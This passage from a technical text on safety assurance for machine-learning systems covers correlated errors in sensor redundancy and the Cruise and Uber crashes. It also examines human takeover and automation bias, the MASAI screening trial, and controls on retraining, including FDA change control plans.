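Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that architecture did matter. On the same kind of photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other types of model, such as random forests. This is compatible with the result from Gottschalk and colleagues, who compared only convolutional networks. Li and colleagues used small training sets and did not try to make the models accurate. A developer who wants a very different model for camera images may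 have to accept much lower accuracy.

Different sensors seem more promising. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) used real sensors. They ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. The last two columns below are calculated from their published shares.

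| Objects | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

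Both sensors struggle with objects that are distant, small or hidden, which accounts for some of the correlation. Even at the lowest correlation, 0.16, two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands fail together about once in 6,200, not once in a million as multiplying their failure rates would suggest. The correlation for such rare failures could be higher or lower than for the common misses the study counted, and the study did not separate results by weather or lighting.

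Some faults also defeat the protection gained from using different types of sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and cases where internal sensor wear and bad weather together produce symptoms that look like ordinary clutter.

A developer could try to show by testing that the correlation is negligible, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Either way, the developer would need roughly three million labelled cases to claim a joint failure rate of one in a million. Redundancy can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work showing that several versions of a program may deliver useful gains even without independence. A second channel that catches 80 percent of the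 first one's errors reduces the risk fivefold, which is useful as long as the developer claims no larger reduction in the safety case.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

An industrial robot can usually reach a safe state by cutting power to its motors, and a car can often do so by braking to a stop. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so its fallback channel has to keep it flying until it can land.

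A fallback channel is more likely to fail before reaching a safe state if it has to run for longer. Suppose it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour while in use. If it needs 5 seconds to stop a car, the chance that it fails in that time is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. If it has to fly an aircraft for two hours to the nearest suitable runway, the chance is 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than a thousand times higher. The aircraft's fallback channel must also handle wind, other traffic and the landing, which makes it harder to keep simple enough to verify.

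Alternatively, the fallback channel can get the aircraft out of danger and hand control back. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers only "terminal" recovery controllers, which never hand control back, and leaves the return of control to future work. *Neural Simplex Architecture* includes a condition for switching back. If that condition is too close to the one for switching away, the system may alternate rapidly between controllers. In the braking example, the learned controller might regain control only once the gap was well above 46.5 metres. Handing control back works after a brief error, but a learned controller with a blinded camera may fail again straight away.

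### The Cruise collision

Choosing a safe state can be hard even when a car is able to stop. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an investigation commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next.

The taxi had lost track of her as a pedestrian, but it detected an unidentified obstacle and braked. This kind of response does not depend on recognising a person, but it came only a quarter of a second before impact, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. A front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with her underneath. About 0.05 seconds later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

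In its recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise explained that its software chose between pulling over and staying put based on the type of collision, including where the impact occurred. The software was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and it mistook this frontal impact for one, partly because the taxi's body blocked the LiDAR's view of the area right in front of it. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a trapped person. The taxi stopped only because a slipping wheel put it into a degraded mode; otherwise it could have dragged her up to 100 feet.

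The investigation found no hardware or software failure, so the manoeuvre worked as designed, but it was wrong for the situation because any movement was dangerous with a person under the car. The industry calls the target of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimises it. In terms of the simplex architecture, the taxi had a fallback action, but its estimate of its own state was wrong.

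Cruise estimated that before it updated the software, a collision of this kind that could seriously injure someone would happen once every 10 to 100 million miles on average, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. This flaw alone would have led to a failure rate 25 to 250 times the York limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed it.

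Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should not move until it has located all vulnerable road users, including anyone underneath it. But a stopped car can block an ambulance or cause another crash, and Cruise had already faced criticism for stranded taxis that held up traffic. On a level crossing, staying put could be the worst choice. The system therefore has to use its perception of the scene to choose a safe state, even though the collision may have made that perception unreliable.

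Koopman considers a short wait for remote assistance justified even if it disrupts traffic. According to his shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the taxi started a request for guidance but did not wait for a reply. The remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over.

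## Handing over to a human

Many safety arguments depend on a person stepping in when a learned component fails. For example, a driver takes the wheel, a second radiologist reads the scan, or a remote operator directs a stranded car. How much risk this removes depends on how often the system hands over to the person and how often the person then does the right thing in time.

### The steps of an escalation

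A handover succeeds only if every step succeeds. The table gives invented figures for a car whose lane detector has made a hazardous error. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Time | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises that it needs help | 0.5 s | 0.80 |
| The driver notices the alert | 1.0 s | 0.99 |
| The driver grasps the situation | 2.0 s | 0.96 |
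| The driver chooses the right response | 0.5 s | 0.97 |
| The driver carries it out in time | 0.5 s | 0.98 |

The last four probabilities multiply to about 0.90, so drivers correct 90 percent of the errors that the system escalates. Because the system escalates only 80 percent of all errors, drivers correct 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of them, leaving 28 percent uncorrected. Perfect drivers would reduce the uncorrected share to 20 percent. Escalating 95 percent of errors to the same imperfect drivers would reduce it to 14.5 percent. Better alerts and training therefore cannot make up for a runtime monitor that misses many errors.

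The steps may also fail for the same reason. Low sun that hides the lane markings from the camera can dazzle the driver too, so the 90 percent figure may be much lower for the errors that matter.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets handover rules for automated lane keeping. The car drives itself on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver can use the car's display for other activities until the system issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

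If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the sequence looks like this if the car keeps its speed until the manoeuvre begins:

| Time after the demand | Distance covered | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The car alerts the driver by a visual signal and by sound or vibration, and suspends other activities on its display |
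| 4 s | 144 m | Latest moment for a stronger warning, which must include vibration |
| 10 s | 361 m | Earliest normal start of the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 19 s | 524 m | The car comes to a standstill |

For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the event.

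An unexpected obstacle leaves far less time. The sensors of a car approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, which leaves the system about half a second to react. A driver watching a film cannot help in that time, so the regulation requires the car to stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself. The ten seconds are for when the automation can keep driving safely a little longer, such as in worsening weather. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

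The car must also check that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. If not, the car warns the driver and issues a transition demand at most 15 seconds later. If a driver loses consciousness just after a confirmation, a car with the slowest permitted checks could travel for 55 seconds, or almost 2 kilometres, before starting to stop. This is tolerable if the automation is working, but if it fails during that time, nobody is there to take over.

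### How long drivers take

Takeover time is usually the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect.

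*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that the average takeover time in these studies was 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average appears to come from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry, so it does not show that they needed 20 seconds. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds took 3.04. Takeover time therefore reflects both how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly the situation requires them to.

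According to other reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds is adequate. That supports the ten-second rule for a typical driver, but safety depends on those who respond slowly. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a normal distribution, about 1 driver in 1,000 would need more than ten seconds. Real takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, however, and a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, gives about 1 in 80 for the same average and standard deviation.

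Measured takeover times are also a poor guide to how well people drive afterwards. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that their meta-analysis covered takeover time, not takeover quality, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of times. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds but swerves into the next lane still has a short takeover time. Regulation 157 partly addresses this problem. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a takeover demand, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. However, a driver who is looking at the road may not yet understand what is wrong.

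The evidence conflicts on whether heavier traffic shortens or lengthens takeover time. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a 65 percent reduction in takeover time and heavier traffic with a smaller reduction. But in an experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Heavy traffic may make drivers hurry and also give them more to look at, so its net effect could depend on the scene.

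Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. Giving every driver much longer could lead some to treat a very early request as a false alarm. The proposal still needs testing, and it adds another prediction that can be wrong. If the car underestimates how absorbed a driver is, it may give that driver too little time.

### The Tempe crash

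A driver who receives a request to take over at least knows she is expected to act, but in many test vehicles the driver has to notice the system's mistakes unprompted. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car driving itself at night killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

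| Time before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not yet detected her | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 s, without an alert | Still looking down |
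| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road, since about 1 s before impact |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Begins to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was crossing the road. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had introduced the one-second suppression to avoid violent braking on false alarms and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

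An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, according to the NTSB. An alert when the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably have come too late, since the average takeover time in the studies above is more than twice that. Automatic braking at that moment could have helped more. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, based on the recorded speeds. It would have needed about 21 metres to stop at 0.92 g, the deceleration police found it could achieve on that road, if the brakes had responded instantly. Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 g and did not brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, which simulations and a track test suggest could have prevented the collision or reduced its severity.

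The operator had been streaming a video throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console 34 percent of the time the car was moving, so a failure at a random moment had about a one in three chance of happening while her eyes were off the road. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but she was not watching for errors that came without one.

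The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and describes it as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it rarely fails. By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. Researchers have also found this complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aircraft accidents. Making a component more reliable therefore makes a person less likely to catch its remaining errors.

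Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car video. Afterward, it restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that warn operators and inform a supervisor when they look away for several seconds. These measures target the known failure, but the NTSB says only that they begin to address the deficiencies.

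### Too much trust in an answer

A machine's output can mislead even someone who is paying full attention. Automation bias is the tendency to give that output too much weight, even when other evidence contradicts it. It matters most when the person sees the output before forming a judgement, such as when software marks a suspicious area on a scan before the radiologist has assessed it.

Suppose that a radiologist working alone judges 90 percent of scans correctly and the software judges 95 percent correctly. When the radiologist sees the software's answer, she is right on 97 percent of the scans it gets right, but on only half of those it gets wrong. Together they are right on

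0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 94.7 percent

of scans. That is better than the radiologist alone and slightly worse than the software alone. A developer who multiplied the two separate error rates, 5 and 10 percent, would claim that only 0.5 percent of errors remain. The real figure in this example is 5.3 percent, more than ten times as high.

Experimenters can measure the bias by having radiologists read comparable scans with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. The result that matters for a safety case is their accuracy with wrong advice. An ordinary trial provides little data on this, because good software is seldom wrong. Experimenters therefore have to insert extra errors, but a radiologist who meets one every few scans may become more suspicious than she would be in a hospital, which would make the measured bias too small.

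### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that people and a machine-learning component can share safety-related work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

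*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

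| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the trial shows that the new procedure is not unacceptably worse. Because the confidence interval includes no change and a modest increase, the result does not support the AusDoc headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

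The improvement in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but its benefit is harder to judge. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. The AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers found at screening would not have appeared as interval cancers during follow-up. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

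The radiologists' task was easier than the Tempe operator's in several ways. A radiologist read every mammogram, so no woman depended on the software raising an alarm. The radiologists did not have to react within seconds, and they were doing work they were trained for and did every day. The trial measured the outcome of the whole procedure instead of assuming that the software's and the radiologists' error rates could be multiplied. Its results don't show how often radiologists overlooked a cancer because the software had not marked it. A hospital that let the software clear low-risk images with no human reader would need new evidence that this was safe.

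### Choosing which cases to hand over

MASAI assigned a second reader according to the risk of cancer. A confidence threshold instead hands over the cases on which the model is least sure. Neither considers whether the person will do any better. Learned deferral trains the system to estimate this too, and to hand over case x when

P(model wrong | x) > P(person wrong | x)

Suppose that a hospital has equal numbers of two kinds of X-ray, and a doctor has time to read half of them.

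| | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faint fractures | 20% | 30% |
| Fractures beside metal implants | 10% | 2% |

A confidence threshold would send the doctor the faint fractures, because the model does worst on them. The overall error rate would be (30 + 10)/2 = 20 percent, higher than for the model alone (15 percent) or the doctor alone (16 percent). Learned deferral would send her the X-rays with implants instead, for an overall error rate of (20 + 2)/2 = 11 percent.

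To learn such a rule, developers need the doctors' own answers on many cases as well as the correct answers. The rule then fits those doctors at the workload they had when they gave those answers. If the hospital hires less experienced doctors, or the same doctors have to read twice as many scans an hour, the doctors' error rate may rise and the rule will send them cases that the model would have handled better. The system also has to estimate the doctors' and the model's error rates from its training data, so either estimate may be badly wrong on a kind of scan it has never seen.

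### Remote assistance

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which set common safety requirements and a shared validation method (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The drafters were still amending the fallback requirements that spring, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

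Remote staff can either drive the car or only advise it while it keeps control. Either way, they first have to connect and understand the scene. Cruise's operators took up to five seconds to connect, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time. Remote assistance therefore cannot prevent an imminent collision. It can help decide whether a car that has reached a safe state should leave it, provided that the car waits for an answer.

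Sharing operators among cars saves money but introduces a common cause of failure. Suppose five operators look after 100 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and a request takes a minute on average. If requests arrive at random, the standard formula for call centres gives a 3 percent chance that a car has to wait. Now suppose a power cut knocks out the traffic lights across the city and all 100 cars ask at once. At a minute each, the last car waits 19 minutes for an operator, perhaps while blocking an ambulance. The average response time on ordinary days would not reveal the risk of such a delay.

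Remote operators are also prone to automation bias. If the car shows an operator its own interpretation of the scene, with the trapped pedestrian missing, she may approve a dangerous manoeuvre. Raw images from every camera would give her a better chance of noticing the error but would take longer to examine.

### What a requirement on the handover must specify

EASA groups aviation AI into four levels by the relationship between the system and its human user:

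| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions |
| 1 | The system helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | The system and the person work together, and the system makes decisions or acts under human oversight |
| 3 | The system operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

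These levels describe how people and the system divide the work, but they don't address whether people can do their part. The Tempe operator had the kind of role Level 2 describes, since the car drove itself under her supervision, but the role required sustained vigilance, which people are bad at. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operation, and how the developer has dealt with alerts, explanations, override and training.

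A requirement should specify the answers to such questions as figures that testers can check. The entries below are examples for a car that drives itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Workload | The driver may use the car's display but need not watch the road; at most one unnecessary demand in 10 hours |
| Warning time | At least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop, except after a severe failure |
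| Information shown | The reason for the demand and the direction of any hazard, with sound and vibration |
| Training | One practice takeover before first use, repeated every year |
| Performance of driver and car together | In at least 95% of first unexpected demands, the driver regains stable control or the car stops safely, with 95% confidence |
| No response | The car reaches a safe state without the driver |

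Testing the performance entry requires 59 drivers to take over without a failure. They must be different drivers because people respond faster after their first takeover. Many of the simulator studies that Zhang and colleagues combined had about 20 participants. Even if all 20 took over successfully, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent. The test drivers also need to have driven uneventfully for long enough to become complacent, and a half-hour simulator session may be too short for that.

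Records from cars in use can supply more data. The United Nations regulation requires a recorder that logs every transition demand, the reason for it and any minimum risk manoeuvre, so a manufacturer can count how often drivers fail to respond. The recorder cannot log a demand that the system never issued. Errors that triggered no demand made up 20 of the 28 percent that got through in the first example. The manufacturer has to look for these errors in crashes and in cases where a driver took over without being asked.

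## Controls on retraining and updates

A manufacturer that finds errors in cars already on the road will usually want to retrain the model, and it may also need to update the model because the world has changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the right answer to the same input changes. For example, a new type of electric scooter causes data drift, while a new law that changes what drivers must do at a familiar sign causes concept drift.

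Each update puts earlier safety evidence in doubt. An engineer who corrects one comparison in a conventional program can often show which other functions depend on it. Retraining can change parameters throughout a network, and nobody can trace the effects of those changes that way.

### New errors at the same accuracy

If the old and new versions of a model each make 100 errors on the same 10,000 test cases, their accuracy is identical, but the new version may fail on the same 100 cases or on 100 different ones.

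| Errors both versions make | Old errors corrected | New errors | Error rate after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1% |
| 1 (the average if errors are independent) | 99 | 99 | 1% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1% |

New errors matter even if the total number stays the same, because the developers chose and tested the safeguards with the old errors in mind. A runtime monitor that caught all 300 of the old model's hazardous errors may miss many of the new ones. A driver who has learned to watch the car closely at one junction may be unprepared for an error at another.

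An update also weakens the evidence from past operation. Suppose the old version has driven 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, which supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the update has a 2 percent chance of introducing a fault that causes one failure in a million hours, that possibility adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the expected hourly rate. To rely on the old record, the developers would have to show that the chance of such a fault is much lower than 2 percent.

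### Regression tests and limits on new errors

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. For a learned component, the team can keep safety-relevant cases, such as past incidents and the hazardous scenarios in the safety case, and run both the old and new versions on them. The requirement should limit new errors separately from the overall error rate. By the 3/p rule, if 3,000 independent cases produce no new errors, the team can be 95 percent confident that the update breaks fewer than 1 case in 1,000.

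A limit of zero new errors can block an update that could save lives, such as one that corrects 500 dangerous errors and introduces three. The team can instead examine each new error and allow an exception if the harm is minor or another safeguard reliably prevents it.

### Using the same test again

A fixed test set makes versions easy to compare, but it becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose 20 versions each have a true error rate of 1 percent, and developers test them on the same 1,000 cases. Each version will make 10 errors on average. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically make about 5, so the developers would select a version that looks twice as good as it is. The effect is smaller when versions share many errors, as successive versions usually do.

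Developers can limit the problem by learning only whether each version passed. Suppose ten successive versions face a test that allows no errors, and the developers may train each one differently depending on the earlier results. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions, and so on up to 512 possible tenth versions, which makes 1,023 in all. Dividing the permitted 5 percent by 1,023 raises the number of cases needed from 3/p to 9.9/p, so a test set 3.3 times as large can serve for all ten versions. The calculation fails if the developers see which cases went wrong, and it doesn't help when the test data no longer resemble current conditions.

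### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new version processes live inputs while the old one stays in control. The two versions disagree whenever the new one gets wrong a case that the old one gets right, so engineers can find the new errors by labeling only the disagreements, perhaps 200 cases out of 10,000. They will not find errors that both versions make. Shadow running also does not fully test a model that steers, because the new version's commands do not affect what the camera sees next.

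A staged release puts the new version in a small part of the fleet first. The table assumes a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day, and a first stage of 100 cars for two weeks.

| Failures caused by the update, per hour | Expected in 100 cars | Expected if all 10,000 had the update |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 14 | 1,400 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 | 140 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.014 | 1.4 |

Staging greatly reduces the harm from common faults but will almost certainly miss the fault in the bottom row. It can also miss a common fault if the first cars never meet the conditions that trigger it. In a release staged in July, for example, the first cars would encounter few school buses.

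Rollback returns the fleet to the previous version. Developers have to keep that version compatible with current hardware and decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. If the update removed a hazard, rolling back restores it, so the cars may also need a temporary restriction, such as avoiding certain roads.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes when it first authorises the device. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The 2024 edition recommends the same parts and explains each in detail.

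The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The description should give the reason for each change, how often updates are likely, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same updates. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

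The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change, under four headings:

- **Data management** covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data and keep test data away from the developers. If it will reuse the test data, the FDA asks how it will prevent developers from learning too much about them.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a detected drift.
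- **Performance evaluation** covers the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The manufacturer should compare the new version with both the original and the most recent one.
- **Update procedures** cover installation, information for users, monitoring and, where applicable, rollback.

Comparing each update with both the previous version and the original prevents a gradual decline. If a plan allows sensitivity to fall by up to 5 percentage points from the previous version, three updates could each lose 4 points and still pass, given large enough tests. Together they would lower sensitivity by 12 points, which only the comparison with the original would prevent.

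If a version misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a scanner was faulty, but a manufacturer that blames the scanner too quickly gives a weak model another chance to pass.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It must also cover the combined effect of the changes and how they affect each other and the rest of the device. Two retrained functions may each pass alone but work badly together if one uses the other's output.

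One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. A retrained version that meets both conditions needs no new submission. In a second scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan does not cover that change, because the protocol has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

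The margin in this example applies only to average sensitivity, so an update could stay within it and still introduce new errors. An update that detected 50 patients the old version had missed, but missed 50 the old version had detected, would leave sensitivity unchanged. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will evaluate high-risk groups, and that evaluation would reveal the problem if the newly missed patients had something in common that the manufacturer had thought to check.

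Few devices have such plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that researchers led by Patryk Dabek found plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4 percent. The researchers worked from FDA databases, which showed a list of modifications for 90 percent of the 43 plans, a protocol for 83 percent, a way of notifying users for 74 percent and an impact assessment for 72 percent. Some plans may include parts that do not appear in the public record. The researchers call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers remain unidentified. However, plans are optional, and a manufacturer that expects no significant changes does not need one.

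### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest scans. Its second version adds a model that also considers age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version when those data are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the 300 patients used to validate the original. Some of the researchers were from the manufacturer.

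The first version was right about 222 patients and the second about 228. Because the two agreed on 290, the update must have corrected 8 errors and introduced 2. The published confidence intervals imply that one of the new errors was to miss a patient with the disease whom the first version had identified. A split of 8 to 2 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers accept that the improvement is not statistically significant.

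The plan allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 10 percentage points, equivalent to missing about 8 more of the 83 patients with the disease. The first version had identified only 34 of them, so an update could lose almost a quarter of those correct diagnoses and stay within the margin. A separate minimum of 30 percent sensitivity prevents repeated losses of that size. Reusing the 300 test patients probably caused little bias, because they were reused only once and the model was trained on other patients. Results for a tenth update tested on the same patients would be less trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not a new independent validation.

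### Models that learn in use

A frozen model keeps the same parameters until the developer releases a new version, whereas a model that learns in use changes them during operation and so can adjust to an ageing sensor or an individual patient. Most safety rules exclude such learning because they depend on evidence about a fixed version. If each of 10,000 cars learns from its own journeys, the fleet soon contains 10,000 different models, none of which was tested, and developers can no longer pool the cars' mileage as evidence about one system.

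A model that keeps learning in operation also needs a source of correct answers. If it treats its own confident outputs as correct, it may reinforce its errors. A car that learns from a month of driving on dry motorways may also get worse at handling snow, and the problem may go unnoticed until winter.

The FDA does not rule out automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan for such updates is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". Narrow boundaries can make updates practical to test. If software may only move an alarm threshold between 0.90 and 0.97, testers can check the device across the whole range before release, whereas they could not test every combination of a million parameters.

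### Detecting drift

A runtime monitor flags individual inputs, whereas a drift detector compares large groups of them. It might compare this week's image brightness or patient ages with those in the training data. The drift alarm should depend on the size of the change, because with a million images a day even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

Developers need true labels to show that a model has got worse, but Naveed and colleagues point out that these are often unavailable during operation. Developers then track changes in the inputs or in the model's outputs instead. Input drift does not show that performance has fallen, and both substitutes can miss important changes. For example, the two versions of Fibresolve disagreed about 10 patients but each flagged 63, so a detector that tracked only the share of positive results would have registered no difference.

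True labels can take a long time to arrive. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 1 to 2 percent. In 2,000 cases, the expected number of errors rises from 20 to 40. An alarm set at 32 errors would detect the change about nine times in ten and go off falsely less than 1 percent of the time. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day needs 100 days to collect those cases. Among the Fibresolve patients, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. With a similar delay, the clinic would need more than ten months to detect the change, and by then the model would have made about 63 extra errors. Checking only the first diagnoses to arrive would be quicker, but these probably come from the easier cases.

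When developers detect input drift, they can shorten the delay by having experts label a sample straight away. This does little to detect concept drift, where the inputs look normal, so someone also has to watch for changes in laws, medical definitions and working practices.

### From a field failure to new data

Finding 3-3 of the National Academies report concerns how engineers use failures in the field to guide the collection of new data. After an incident, they have to preserve the sensor recordings, reproduce the failure and establish which part of the system caused it. They then decide what kind of situation the incident represents and collect many other examples of it. If a car hits a cyclist towing a trailer, for instance, the team needs varied examples of trailers for training and a separate set for verification. After releasing the update, the team has to check whether the failures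 have become rarer in use.

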